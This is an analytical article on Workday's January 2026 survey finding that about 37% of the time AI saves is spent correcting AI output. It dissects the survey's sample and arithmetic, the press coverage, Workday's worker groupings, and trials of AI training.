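# The Workday survey of January 2026 on time lost to correcting AI output

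## What the survey asked and what it found

Workday is an American company that sells online software for managing personnel and finances. In November 2025 it asked 3,200 people at large organisations how many hours artificial intelligence (AI) tools save them at work each week, and how many hours they then spend correcting poor AI output. Most reported saving between one and seven hours a week. Workday calculated that the corrections take up about 37% of the time saved, and called this loss an "AI tax on productivity". News sites and trade magazines repeated the figure in January 2026, often as "nearly 40%".

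### The sample and the questions

Hanover Research ran the survey online for Workday. Built In's profile *Hanover Research* describes the firm as doing custom market research for a fixed annual fee. Workday published the results on 14 January 2026 in *Beyond Productivity: Measuring the Real Value of AI*, shortly before the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

All 3,200 respondents worked full time for employers with at least $100 million in annual revenue and at least 150 staff. Half were what Workday calls leaders (directors and above), and half were what it calls employees (managers and below). By region, 700 respondents worked in North America, 1,250 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 1,250 in Asia-Pacific. Respondents had to use AI or be personally exposed to it in their daily work, and leaders also needed some influence over their employer's AI strategy. Hanover put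 some questions only to the 1,601 employees.

The sample therefore leaves out small firms, part-time staff and anyone who has no contact with AI. It also gives directors and executives half the weight, far more than their share of a typical workforce, so the results disproportionately reflect senior staff.

The 37% comes from two questions. Hanover asked respondents to estimate how much time AI saves them each week on their work tasks, and how long they spend each week "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others". Respondents answered in ranges, such as one to two hours. Both answers are respondents' own estimates rather than timed or logged figures. Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more* pointed out that Workday did not specify which AI products the respondents were using or who made them.

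### Rework, checking and time saved

Workday illustrates the problem with the example of a team that uses a newly adopted AI tool to make slides for an important meeting with senior leaders. The tool produces the slides quickly and they look polished, but the story lacks context, nobody can tell where the data came from, and the tone is wrong for the audience. The team then spends several days verifying and rewriting slides that were supposed to save time.

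Suppose that an analyst would need ten hours to make the deck by hand and needs two with the AI tool. The analyst reports in a survey that AI saved eight hours. This is the gross time saved, meaning the saving the worker sees before subtracting time spent on repairs. The deck goes to a colleague, who spends an hour tracing the numbers back to their sources. This hour is checking, which is time spent finding out whether AI output is right, whether or not it then needs fixing. Several slides turn out to be wrong, and the colleague spends three more hours on rework, which means clarifying, correcting and rewriting them. The net time saved is the gross time saved minus the rework, or five hours. The share lost is three hours out of eight, or 37.5%, which is almost exactly the proportion Workday found across its whole sample. In Workday's own version of this example, the repairs go on for days,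 and a deck like that could easily take up more time than the tool saved.

This sum leaves out the colleague's hour of checking, which is also lost time. Counting it would raise the loss from three hours to four, half of the original saving. It therefore matters whether the 37% includes checking, and Workday's own descriptions differ. The report's method page lists clarifying, correcting and rewriting, while the press release, Workday (2026), describes the same lost time as "correcting errors, rewriting content, and verifying outputs". Respondents presumably saw something close to the narrower wording, since the method page describes what they estimated. Some will have included checking anyway, because in practice people find and fix faults in the same sitting. The safest reading is that the 37% measures rework plus an unknown amount of checking. It is unclear whether the figure includes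 time spent confirming output that turns out to be fine.

### The headline figures

Among the employees Workday surveyed, 87% use AI at least a few times a week and 46% use it daily. Workday presents this as evidence that adoption is high, but the evidence is weak because Hanover had already screened out anyone without exposure to AI. The 87% measures how often people who have AI at work use it, not what share of workers have it.

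Seventy-seven percent of respondents consider themselves more productive because of AI than they were a year earlier, and 85% say it saves them one to seven hours a week. In a forty-hour week, that range is 2.5% to 17.5% of working time. Workday does not give a global breakdown within the range, or report how many of the remaining 15% save less than an hour and how many save more than seven.

Workday calculated the 37% by dividing the total time respondents spend on rework by the total time they save. The company paraphrases this as nearly four of every ten hours gained going into fixing AI output. Taken at face value, the survey therefore found a substantial net saving of a little over six of every ten hours, which is easy to miss because most of the report is about the loss.

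Workday also puts the time lost to fixing AI output at 1.5 weeks a year for each "highly engaged" employee. With forty-hour weeks, that is 60 hours a year, or a little over an hour a week. The company says that only 14% of employees "consistently achieve net-positive outcomes" from AI. It does not explain the basis for this figure, which is hard to reconcile with an average net saving of more than 60%.

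Workday also released separate results for individual countries, which show people's answers in more detail. In Australia, Tarre (2026), in *AI productivity gains undermined by rising rework burden*, reported that 47% save four to seven hours a week and 37% spend one to two hours correcting or rewriting poor output. Australians used AI less than the sample as a whole, with 21% using it daily and another 51% a few times a week, yet 75% felt more productive. In Britain, 39% used AI daily and 45% of employees said they spent one to two hours a week on rework, according to IT Brief UK's *AI 'productivity paradox' as rework erodes time gains* (2026). Workday's press release for Singapore, *More Singapore organisations using AI but reworking outputs dampens productivity* (2026), reported that about half of respondents there lose at least an hour a week to rework and 12% lose two to four hours.

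These national groups must be fairly small, since the survey had 1,250 respondents across all of Asia-Pacific, so gaps of a few points between countries mean little. The answers still give a rough idea of how much time rework takes. People who report it commonly put it at an hour or two a week, so the slide deck that took days to fix looks like an unusually bad case.

The time AI saves, net of rework, does not necessarily become free time. Workday found that 32% of organisations increase workloads when AI saves time. Human Resources Online's *Half of Singapore employees surveyed spend at least an hour weekly* reported that six in ten respondents in Singapore said their employers now expect a significantly higher volume of output. The same article reported that six in ten said their stress and risk of burnout had gone down since AI arrived, so most of them do not seem to have felt worse off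 for the heavier load.

### How the press presented it

Axios covered the survey on the day it was published and kept the 37% figure. It focused on how AI speeds up work while adding more of it, and linked the survey to "workslop", a recent term for AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to repair. Gerrit Kazmaier, Workday's president of product and technology, told Axios that there was "a big productivity paradox". People usually get faster as they master a tool, but Kazmaier argued that with AI they also learn how it goes wrong, and so inspect its output more. The example was people who run the same prompt through several AI models and compare the answers. By the definitions above, this is checking, and it need not lead to rework.

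Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) gave the share as nearly 40%, and its reporter recognised the experience. After asking AI to arrange data in a table, the reporter has to confirm that every value is correct. This is also a case of checking. If every value is right, the reporter has still spent the time, but a respondent who took Hanover's question literally would have entered zero. The example suggests that readers took the 37% to cover more than the survey question asked about.

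Quartz also used the 37% figure and quoted Workday's phrase about an AI tax. Its subheading described employees cleaning up "hallucinations and errors", hallucinations being false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Semafor also named hallucinations as the problem technology companies have to fix. Workday's complaint was broader, because a model that never invented a fact could still produce a slide deck that lacked context or misjudged the tone. Workday, which sells AI products itself, mostly blamed employers who had added AI to jobs without rewriting the job descriptions or training the staff.

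Workday first rounded the figure of 37% to "nearly 40%", above the text of its press release. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* and The Tribune's *Nearly 40% of AI time savings are lost to rework* also rounded up, and Cawley (2026), in *Study*, an article for the site Tech.co, gave the figure as 40%. Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review* was among the few to keep the exact figure in a headline. The rounding does little harm, since for somebody who saves five hours a week, 37% is an hour and 51 minutes and 40% is two hours.

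Other changes distorted the result more. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* said in its headline that most of the saved time "is being thrown away", although the article put the loss at nearly 40%. It also described all 3,200 respondents as business leaders, when half were managers or below. HR Dive appended a correction because its first version misstated the share of the gains that goes to rework. Journal of Accountancy's *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value* quoted a summary of the report in which nearly 40% of "value" is lost to rework and misalignment, but the two questions behind the calculation were about hours. A ratio of hours doesn't measure lost value, because an hour spent repairing a board presentation may be worth more or less to the employer than an hour saved on routine email.

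The figure of 1.5 weeks a year changed the most as it was repeated, mostly in Workday's own publications. In the report it applies to highly engaged employees. The web page that offers the report for download, Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI*, gives it as the time lost "per employee". A post on the company's blog with the same title as the report, Workday's *Beyond Productivity* (2026), raises it to nearly two weeks per employee and adds checking to the claim, attributing the loss to "checking and re-working". Brightmine's *Employees waste 1.5 weeks a year 'correcting' AI output* includes the words "highly engaged" in its text but not in its headline, and it presents the British answers on daily use and weekly rework as if they described employees in general.

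Workday's next survey did not repeat the measurement. In March 2026 the polling firm Harris questioned 6,100 AI users in finance, personnel, IT and operations, at organisations with 500 or more employees. Workday's *New Research Reveals the Reason Work Feels Harder Than It Should* covers the work of moving information between unconnected computer systems, which takes 20% of respondents more than seven hours a week. That work includes some double-checking of AI output, but Workday published no new ratio of rework to time saved, so the 37% still comes from the November 2025 answers.

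## How the 37 per cent was calculated

Workday explains its arithmetic in a few lines on the last page of the report. The company replaced every range that respondents chose with its midpoint, so an answer of one to two hours became an hour and a half. It then added up all the rework, added up all the time saved, and divided:

AI tax = total hours of rework ÷ total hours saved

The result for the whole sample was about 37%. Workday calls the calculation "proprietary", but it is an ordinary ratio of two sums. Anyone could repeat it with the answer ranges and the number of people who chose each one, but the company left both out of the report.

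Some of the ranges appear in Workday's national press releases. The Spanish release, *El 74% de los trabajadores españoles se siente más productivo* (2026), reports that most respondents in Spain save one to three hours a week, and the Australian results include a range of four to seven hours. For rework, the French release, *Les entreprises exploitent mal les bénéfices de l’IA* (2026), includes a range of thirty minutes to one hour, the British results include one to two hours, and the Singapore results include two to four.

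A midpoint represents a range fairly when the people in that range are spread evenly across it. If most of those who chose four to seven hours really save about four, a midpoint of 5.5 overstates the time saved, and the 37% is too low. A top range such as "more than seven hours" has no midpoint, so someone had to choose a number for it, and the method page does not give it.

### A worked example

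This example uses invented figures. Four workers answer both questions by choosing under one hour, one to three hours, or four to seven hours. The midpoints of these ranges are 0.5, 2 and 5.5 hours.

| Worker | Hours saved | Hours of rework | Rework as a share of hours saved | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 2 | 36% | 3.5 |
| B | 5.5 | 0.5 | 9% | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
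| All four | 13.5 | 5 | 37% | 8.5 |

Workday's method divides 5 by 13.5, which gives 37%. Averaging the four workers' percentages gives 61%. The results differ because A and B account for 11 of the 13.5 hours saved and so largely determine Workday's figure, while a plain average gives D's half-hour as much weight as B's five and a half hours.

An employer who wants to know how many hours the group has left should use the totals, as Workday did. Of the 13.5 hours saved, 8.5 remain. But the 37% does not show how those hours are spread among the workers. Here B has most of them, and C and D have none. The percentage would be the same if every worker had lost exactly 37%.

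The example also shows how much the ratio depends on the midpoints. If A and B each really saved four hours, the total saving falls to 10.5 hours and the ratio rises to 48%. If they each saved seven, the ratio drops to 30%. Many such errors cancel out in a sample of 3,200, but not if people in a wide range cluster towards one end of it.

### Whose time the ratio compares

The two questions were about different work. The savings question was about respondents' own use of AI, while the rework question was about poor AI output "received from others".

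In the slide deck example, the analyst reports saving eight hours and the colleague reports three hours of rework. The ratio is 37.5%, but neither of them has lost 37.5% of the time they saved. The analyst keeps all eight hours, and the colleague, who saved no time on the deck, loses three.

The 37% is therefore not the share of their own saved time that individual workers spend correcting their own AI output, although most of the coverage read it that way. The Next Web wrote that "you spend the time you saved making sure it was right". Quartz's *AI mistakes limit time savings, Workday finds* said that AI saved respondents one to seven hours a week and that 37% of that time was lost to corrections, as if the same people gained and lost the hours.

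Workday encouraged this reading. The main text of the report and the press release both leave out the words "received from others". The German release, Workday (2026), goes further and describes 44% of respondents as spending one to two hours a week of the time they saved with AI on repairs. Kazmaier told Axios that the most frequent users of AI invest the most time in reviewing and correcting what it produces. In Fortune's *Employees are using 2025 tools inside 2015 job structures* (2026), Aashna Kircher, who runs Workday's products for heads of personnel, spoke of the judgement workers need to assess AI output, and of training that fails to teach it. Both executives were describing people who deal with the results of their own AI use, which is a real problem, but the method page refers to output received from others.

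Respondents may have read the question more broadly than it was worded. Someone who had just spent an hour fixing a chatbot's draft may have entered that time under rework even though no colleague had sent the draft. In Singapore, however, Workday found that the burden fell mostly on managers and directors, who validate, refine and approve what others produce, which suggests that many respondents did answer about other people's work. Without the questionnaire, it is impossible to know how many respondents followed the wording.

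Suppose that worker C in the table spends both hours of rework on documents from colleagues. If C gave up AI, C would lose the two hours it saves and still spend two hours on repairs. It would be more useful for C's employer to find out who is sending the documents.

### The ratio as a balance for a whole organisation

The formula makes more sense for an organisation, which gains an hour when the analyst saves one and loses an hour when the colleague spends one on repairs. On that reading, employers keep about 63% of the time AI saves. This holds only if the survey counted the repairs people make to their own AI output, the savings and the rework come from the same organisations, and the rework would not have existed without AI. None of these conditions is certain to hold, and the true share could be higher or lower than 63%.

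Take people's repairs to their own output. Suppose that the analyst, before sending the deck, spent two hours fixing the tool's mistakes. The true saving is then eight hours, the true rework is five (two by the analyst and three by the colleague), and three hours remain. The true loss is 62.5%. What the survey would have recorded depends on how the analyst answered:

- An analyst who reported the full eight hours would have left the two hours of repairs out of the survey altogether. The formula would give 37.5%, with five hours left, which is two too many.
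- An analyst who compared the ten hours the job used to take with the four it took this time would have reported six. The formula would give 50%, which is still too low, but it would leave three hours, which is correct.

The answer of six seems more natural, since people estimating a saving usually think of how long the whole job took. If most respondents answered like that, the 37% roughly measures the correction work that AI users leave to colleagues, because the users have already subtracted the time they spent on their own corrections. That is close to what other researchers call workslop. The net hours would then be about right, but more than 37% of AI's original saving would be lost.

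The survey also missed repairs by people outside the sample. If the analyst's deck goes to a client at a small firm, the survey counts the analyst's eight hours as a saving but leaves out the three hours the client spends fixing the deck. It also leaves out repairs by part-time colleagues and by staff with no exposure to AI, because Hanover screened them out. Conversely, if a respondent spends an hour repairing a report that an outside agency wrote with AI, the survey counts that hour as rework but leaves out the agency's saving. For a large employer that buys in a lot of written work, this rework could outweigh the repairs it leaves to its clients.

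A more serious reason to think the 37% is too high is that people also send each other poor work without AI. A deck made by hand might have needed an hour of corrections. If so, AI accounts for only two of the colleague's three hours, and the loss is 25% of the eight hours saved, not 37.5%. Workday did not ask how long respondents spent correcting work made without AI, so that time cannot be subtracted. Respondents also had to guess which documents came from AI. Some will have blamed AI for a colleague's mistakes, and others will have corrected AI text without recognising it.

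The make-up of the sample could also have affected the 37%. Half the respondents were directors or above, and people in those jobs receive a lot of other people's work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that everyone saves 3.5 hours, that leaders spend 1.6 hours on rework and that other staff spend one hour. The ratio would be 37% in a sample split evenly between the two groups, but 30% in a company where leaders make up a tenth of the staff. Workday published no breakdown by seniority, so the real effect could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

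Both totals are also self-reported, and people's estimates of their own time can be very inaccurate. An hour spent fixing somebody else's document is annoying and easy to remember, but to estimate time saved, people have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

### The figures in hours

Workday gives no average for the time saved or the time spent on rework, but both can be estimated from its figure of 1.5 weeks of rework a year. At 40 hours a week, that is 60 hours a year, or 1.25 hours a week over 48 working weeks. If those 1.25 hours are 37% of the time saved, AI saves about 3.4 hours a week before rework (8.5% of working time) and about 2.1 hours after it (a little over 5%).

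This is a rough estimate because it combines two figures that may describe different people. Workday applies the 1.5 weeks to each "highly engaged" employee, a term it doesn't define, while the 37% comes from the whole sample. Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise* interpreted the term as meaning frequent AI users. If frequent users do more rework than others, the average respondent spends less than 1.25 hours on it and saves less than 3.4 hours.

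The national results can serve as a check. In France, Workday reported that 82% of AI users spend at least thirty minutes a week on rework and that 38% spend between thirty minutes and an hour. That leaves 18% below half an hour and 44% above an hour. In Singapore, 12% spent two to four hours. If the same 12% holds in France and the remaining 32% spend one to two hours, the midpoints give an average of about 1.2 hours a week. This estimate mixes two countries, one of them with only 200 respondents, but it is close to 1.25. So the 1.5 weeks looks more like what an ordinary respondent loses than what an unusually heavy user loses. Workday's download page, which gives it as the loss per employee, may therefore be more accurate than the report.

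The estimate of 3.4 hours saved also fits the published ranges. Of the respondents, 85% save one to seven hours a week. If they all chose either one to three hours or four to seven, and the remaining 15% all save less than an hour, an average of 3.4 requires about 46% of the sample to be in the higher range. The share is smaller if some of the 15% save more than seven hours. In Australia 47% were in the four-to-seven range, while in Spain most people were in the one-to-three range.

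A net saving of two hours a week is worth having, but it is far less than the seven hours some headlines mentioned. If people overestimate their savings by even an hour, the net saving falls by almost half.

### The 14%

Workday does not define the "net-positive outcomes" that, by its account, only 14% of employees consistently achieve. News sites filled the gap in different ways:

- Axios treated the 14% as a survey answer, the share of respondents who "said" they get consistently positive outcomes.
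- HR Dive took it to mean that few people use AI to improve the quality of their work or to support better judgement.
- ERP Today's *Workday Research Finds AI Productivity Gains Are Lost to Rework* took it as the share who still come out ahead after subtracting rework.

ERP Today's reading cannot be right if the other figures are, although it is the most natural reading of a phrase like "net-positive". At an average of 3.4 hours each, 100 respondents would save 340 hours a week, spend 126 on rework and have 214 left. If only 14 of them had a net gain, those 14 would need to gain an average of more than 15 hours a week, or about two working days. Yet 85 of the 100 save no more than seven hours before any rework. The Australian results point the same way. Nearly half of the respondents there save at least four hours a week, and they would all have to spend four hours or more on rework to have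 no net gain.

The 14% could instead be the size of one of the groups into which Workday sorted its respondents, based on whether their time savings and rework were high or low. Workday calls those with high savings and little rework Augmented Strategists, and its report says they "consistently generate net productivity gains". *Designing AI-Ready Roles*, a post on the company blog, places them in the "optimal quadrant". The press release also supports this reading, since it says that 79% of employees with positive AI outcomes had received more training, and the report gives the same figure for Augmented Strategists.

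If this is the answer, the 14% is not the share of people for whom AI saves time overall. In the invented table, if more than three hours counts as a high saving and more than one hour counts as a lot of rework, only B is an Augmented Strategist. A saves just as much time but does two hours of rework, so A would be in the group Workday calls Low-Return Optimists, despite a net saving of 3.5 hours a week. Different cutoffs would change the size of each group, and Workday has not published the ones it used.

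The Hong Kong release, Workday (2026), follows the global press release almost sentence by sentence, but where the global version gives the 14%, it reports that 30% of local employees "consistently receive" AI-generated content good enough to need minimal rework. The 30% seems to come from a question about how often AI output is usable when people receive it. If the global 14% comes from the same question, it measures the quality of that output and is not directly connected with hours. This is weak evidence, since whoever wrote the local release may have substituted a different statistic.

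Workday has also been inconsistent about how the 14% relates to rework. The report introduces the 37% after the 14% with the words "As a result", but the release for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, Workday (2026), presents the 14% as a consequence of time lost to rework. The 14% cannot be used to estimate how many workers gain or lose time until Workday publishes a definition. Workday says in its Singapore release that net productivity gains there "remain positive".

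### Other inconsistencies

A similar problem affects the 77% figure for how carefully people check AI output. In one place, Workday's report says that 77% of Low-Return Optimists check AI output more rigorously than human work. Two pages later, it says that 77% of daily AI users check it at least as rigorously, and the press release repeats this weaker version. The weaker version does not support the "massive hidden workload of verification" that Workday describes alongside the stronger one, because people who check AI output just as they would check a colleague's work do no extra checking per document.

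Workday also uses the figure of 57% for two different findings. In the report, it is the share of Augmented Strategists whose employers invested more in connections within teams. The press release attaches it to the use of saved time for deeper analysis and better decisions. These may be separate results that happen to match, but Workday does not say so.

In the chart of the four groups, the label on the vertical axis also doesn't match the text. According to the text, the axis shows the time people spend fixing AI output, but it is labelled "Net productivity gain". These are different measures, because someone who does no rework and saves no time would be at the good end of the scale for rework but at zero for net gain.

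Another chart, on what leaders do with the time AI saves, gives its source as a survey of 1,700 business leaders, but the November sample had only 1,599. The chart probably comes from a separate Hanover survey. Workday introduces it by referring to an earlier publication, its Global Workforce Report, and Workday's *Stalled Career Growth Is Driving Top Talent to Quit* (2025) mentions a Hanover survey of 1,700 business leaders from July 2025. The chart would then have no bearing on the 37%, but a reader could easily assume that all the charts describe the same people.

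The national releases contain the most obvious mistakes, because several of them confuse a share of people with a share of time:

- The Hong Kong headline says that nearly 60% of AI time savings there go on fixing poor output. The only similar figure in the text is the 58% of employees who lose one to two hours a week, and the release has no ratio of hours to support the headline.
- In the Spanish release, 42% of employees spend up to an hour a week on revising AI content. Workday describes this as above a global average of 37% and presents it as slightly greater "friction". If the 37% is the AI tax, the comparison is between people and hours. If it is the global share of people who chose the same range, a higher figure for Spain could just as well mean less rework, since those people spend no more than an hour.
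- The Benelux release says that employees spend "on average" one to two hours a week on rework and puts 37% in brackets. This appears to be the share who chose that range, in which case the other 63% chose a different one.

A Swedish release, Workday (2026), reports the same measure for the Nordic countries, Europe and the world. In each, nearly 40% of the time saved is spent reworking AI output. The release gives no exact figure or number of respondents.

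None of the results comes with a margin of error. For a simple percentage, it would be just under two percentage points either way in a random sample of 3,200 people, and about seven for the 200 respondents in France. People who answer online surveys are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is greater. The margin for the 37% depends on how widely the hours vary from person to person. Chance alone would probably move the 37% by only a point or two, which is small compared with the effect of the midpoints or of the words "received from others".

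Nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of the calculation, and Workday does not appear to have defended or revised it. Journalists mostly repeated the ratio or noted that the AI products were not named. Workday has kept the broadest wording on its website, where *Transforming the Friction of AI Into Flow* says that for every ten hours gained "we pay back about four hours in rework". This could refer to each worker or to the organisation as a whole.

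## Who does the rework, and whether training reduces it

Workday argues that rework falls mainly on certain kinds of staff, and that employers could reduce it by training people and updating their job descriptions. To support this, Workday sorted its respondents, leaders as well as employees, by how much time AI saves them and how much time they spend correcting poor AI content. It classed each amount as high or low, which gives four groups:

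| | Little time spent fixing | A lot of time spent fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A lot of time saved | Augmented Strategists | Low-Return Optimists |
| Little time saved | Observers | Misaligned Middle |

Augmented Strategists are the group Workday wants other workers to resemble. Of these, 93% use AI to spot patterns they would otherwise miss, and 98% would recommend working for their employer. Most (71%) are aged 35 to 44, and many work in IT or marketing.

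Low-Return Optimists also save a lot of time but do a lot of rework. Sixty-two percent use AI daily, compared with 46% of all employees surveyed, and 56% use it to take on more tasks rather than more valuable ones. Ninety-five percent intend to stay in their role for the next year, but only 56% would choose the same job again.

Members of the Misaligned Middle save little time and still do a lot of rework, the worst balance of the four groups. Most are mid-career staff in human resources (HR) and operations. Seventeen percent worry that relying on AI is weakening their own thinking, and 72% intend to stay in their role for the next twelve months. Observers, who save little and fix little, are also common in HR and operations. A third of them work for organisations with only one or two uses of AI in production.

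When Workday refers to the employees with the most rework, it usually means the Low-Return Optimists, although the Misaligned Middle is in the same half of the scale. Workday has not published the size of any group.

### Age, job and region

Among the employees with the most rework, 46% are aged 25 to 34. Workday concludes that younger staff carry "a disproportionate burden", but that depends on how many people of that age took part, which it does not report. Suppose that 800 of the 3,200 respondents were in the heaviest-rework group, so that 368 of them were aged 25 to 34. The risk of being in the group would then vary as follows:

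| Share of all respondents aged 25 to 34 | Chance of heavy rework at 25 to 34 | Chance of heavy rework at other ages |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 19% |
| 46% | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | 21% | 30% |

The same 46% could therefore mean that younger workers have twice the risk of their colleagues, the same risk, or a lower one. Workday wrote on its blog that people of this age carry 46% of the "rework burden". That treats a share of people as a share of the work, which would be correct only if everyone in the group did the same amount.

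Comparing two of the groups gives better evidence. If 71% of Augmented Strategists are aged 35 to 44, at most 29% can be aged 25 to 34, well below the 46% among Low-Return Optimists. So among people who save a lot of time with AI, the younger ones seem more likely to have a lot of rework. The reason may be seniority rather than age, since a junior analyst may have to repair a bad slide deck that a director could send back. However, Workday's results for Singapore count against this explanation, because managers and directors did most of the rework there.

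The figures by type of job have the same weakness. HR staff make up 38% of the heaviest-rework group, which Workday attributes to the real harm that a mistake in a hiring decision or a compliance document can do. But HR staff are also common among the Observers and the Misaligned Middle. The simplest explanation for their prominence in three of the four groups is that many of the respondents worked in HR.

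Workday reports a figure of 32% for IT, apparently the share of IT staff who are Augmented Strategists. This cannot be compared with the 38% for HR, which is a share of a group, not of a profession. If the unexplained 14% in Workday's report is the share of all employees who are Augmented Strategists, IT staff are more than twice as likely as the average employee to be one. Workday attributes the IT figure to staff using AI for exploratory work, where an imperfect answer is acceptable and easy to refine.

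A survey of 1,100 people who use AI at work, conducted for the software company Zapier, found nearly the reverse. Boulette (2026), in *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop*, reported that staff in engineering, IT and data spent an average of five hours a week fixing AI output, the most of any function, while HR staff spent 3.8. Both results could be right, because Zapier asked about revising AI output in general, whereas Workday's rework question was about output received from others. Programmers may spend hours correcting their own AI-written code but receive little bad work from colleagues.

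Workday says that workers in regions where more organisations reinvest their AI savings in people are more likely to turn saved time into lasting improvements rather than rework, but it gives no figures for rework by region. In North America, only 64% of organisations reinvest in this way, compared with 84% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 89% in Asia-Pacific. Yet 83% of North American employees said AI had made them more productive, the highest share of any region. This is weak evidence against Workday's claim, since people may feel productive while colleagues correct their work. Workday's Swedish release is more relevant, because it gave about the same loss for Europe as for the world. If reinvestment made a large difference, Europe should have lost noticeably less.

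### The case for training and new job descriptions

Workday says that staff who have no guidance on when to trust AI, or on how good its output needs to be, end up checking and correcting everything themselves. It therefore wants employers to put the savings from AI into training, starting with the staff who do the most rework, and to rewrite job descriptions. It says organisations now put 39% of their cost savings from AI into technology and 30% into developing their workforce.

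The best evidence that training reduces rework is the difference in training between the two groups that save a lot of time with AI. Seventy-nine percent of Augmented Strategists report increased skills training, compared with 37% of Low-Return Optimists. If the two groups were equal in size, Augmented Strategists would make up 68% of the people with increased training and 25% of the people without it. This is a strong association, and it can't be explained by one group hardly using AI, since both save a lot of time with it.

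The survey recorded everything at one moment, so it cannot show whether training came before better results with AI. Employers who were already doing well with AI may have had more money for training. People who like their employer may also answer questions about training and wasted time more favourably, and 98% of Augmented Strategists would recommend theirs. The training question was about an increase rather than the amount, so someone who had a thorough course two years ago and nothing since would count as having no increase.

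Workday also defined the groups by the outcome it wanted to explain. Augmented Strategists have little rework because that is the condition for being in the group. Comparing groups defined this way can reveal real causes, as when doctors compare people who have a disease with people who don't, but only if the groups are otherwise alike. Workday's groups differ in age and occupation. Even a sound comparison of this kind would not show how many hours of rework a training course prevents.

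Heavy use could also explain part of the difference. If one in five AI documents needs repair, a team that handles ten a week has two to fix, and a team that handles thirty has six. Workday says 62% of Low-Return Optimists use AI every day but gives no such figure for Augmented Strategists. If the strategists use it just as much, heavy use doesn't explain the difference, and the case for training is stronger.

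Workday's other figures add little. It contrasts the 66% of leaders who call skills training a top investment priority with the 37% of Low-Return Optimists whose access to it has increased. Workday calls this a gap between intention and experience, but the two groups answered different questions. Workday also chose the group with the lowest training figure of the four groups, so a wide gap was likely whatever employers had done.

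The evidence on job descriptions is weaker still. Workday reports that 89% of organisations have updated fewer than half of their roles to reflect AI, and it gives the same figure for the Misaligned Middle. If outdated roles are as common among people who struggle with AI as in the whole sample, they cannot explain why those people struggle. Workday also says that 54% of struggling users have seen no update to the skills their job requires, but it does not give the figure for successful users.

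Workday offers a better argument for redesigning jobs in the practical advice on its blog. It suggests that employers decide in advance which tasks AI may draft and which need a person's judgement, what accuracy and sourcing a finished document needs, and who reviews it. In the earlier example of the slide deck, a rule that every number must have a source would have made the analyst find the sources before sending the deck. The colleague would have spent much less than an hour tracing them, and the analyst might have caught some of the wrong slides. The rule would help even if the AI tool did not change. Workday also argues that without shared standards some people send on work that doesn't hold up while others check far more than they need to. This is plausible, and shared standards would be cheap for an employer to try, but the survey did not test the idea.

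### Trials of training

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have timed how long workers with and without training spend correcting AI output. The closest trials measured how much people use AI, what they use it for and how well they do with it.

In the largest, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received an AI legal assistant called JudgeGPT and a course on using it, with six 90-minute lectures and practical assignments. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course had entered more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those who had JudgeGPT and the general course.

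The specific course also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely and checking takes longer. This is the most direct evidence that training can reduce rework, since the course steered judges away from the tasks most likely to need it. But they also used the tool about four times as much, so the total time they spent on corrections could have gone up or down.

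Mehmood and colleagues also found that courts resolved about 6% more cases in districts where a typical share of judges, around a fifth, had received JudgeGPT and the specific course. Appeals per case did not rise, which suggests that the judges were not simply letting more mistakes through. The case figures combine the effects of the tool and the course, so they don't isolate the effect of the course. The increase is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases.

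Even short training can increase AI use. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) had 164 law students take an exam without AI, with optional AI, or with optional AI after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used AI from 26% to 41% and improved grades by 0.27 points, roughly a third of a letter grade. Most of the improvement seems to have come from more students using AI rather than from better use by those who would have used it anyway, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

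If training mainly increases use, it should increase both the time people save and the time they spend on corrections, and surveys show this pattern. *Bridging the Generational AI Gap*, by Jolles and Lordan, draws on a survey of 3,031 people in early 2025, recruited partly through LinkedIn and the professional networks of the London School of Economics and the consultancy Protiviti. IT Brief UK reported that respondents with AI training saved 11 hours a week and those without it saved five. In Zapier's survey, Boulette found that trained workers spent five hours a week on corrections and untrained workers two, yet 94% of the trained said AI made them more productive, against 69% of the untrained. Tech.co similarly found that firms doing more rework report larger gains.

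Together, the two surveys suggest that trained workers lose five hours out of 11 (45%) and untrained workers two out of five (40%). The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence. Still, neither survey indicates that training reduces the share of time lost.

Training could also increase rework by helping people notice more mistakes. Mistakes in AI output that nobody catches before the work is used add nothing to the hours of rework in a survey. If an untrained colleague had passed the faulty slide deck straight to senior leaders, Workday would have recorded no rework. Training that taught the colleague to find the wrong numbers would have improved the presentation but increased the rework recorded in the survey.

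Some evidence suggests that instruction makes people question AI more. In a classroom study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils who had attended a short workshop were less likely to accept vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was likely to produce a poor answer. However, these were children solving science problems, and their extra questions also took time.

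However, training does not reliably stop people from missing AI errors. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice offered to half the doctors on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

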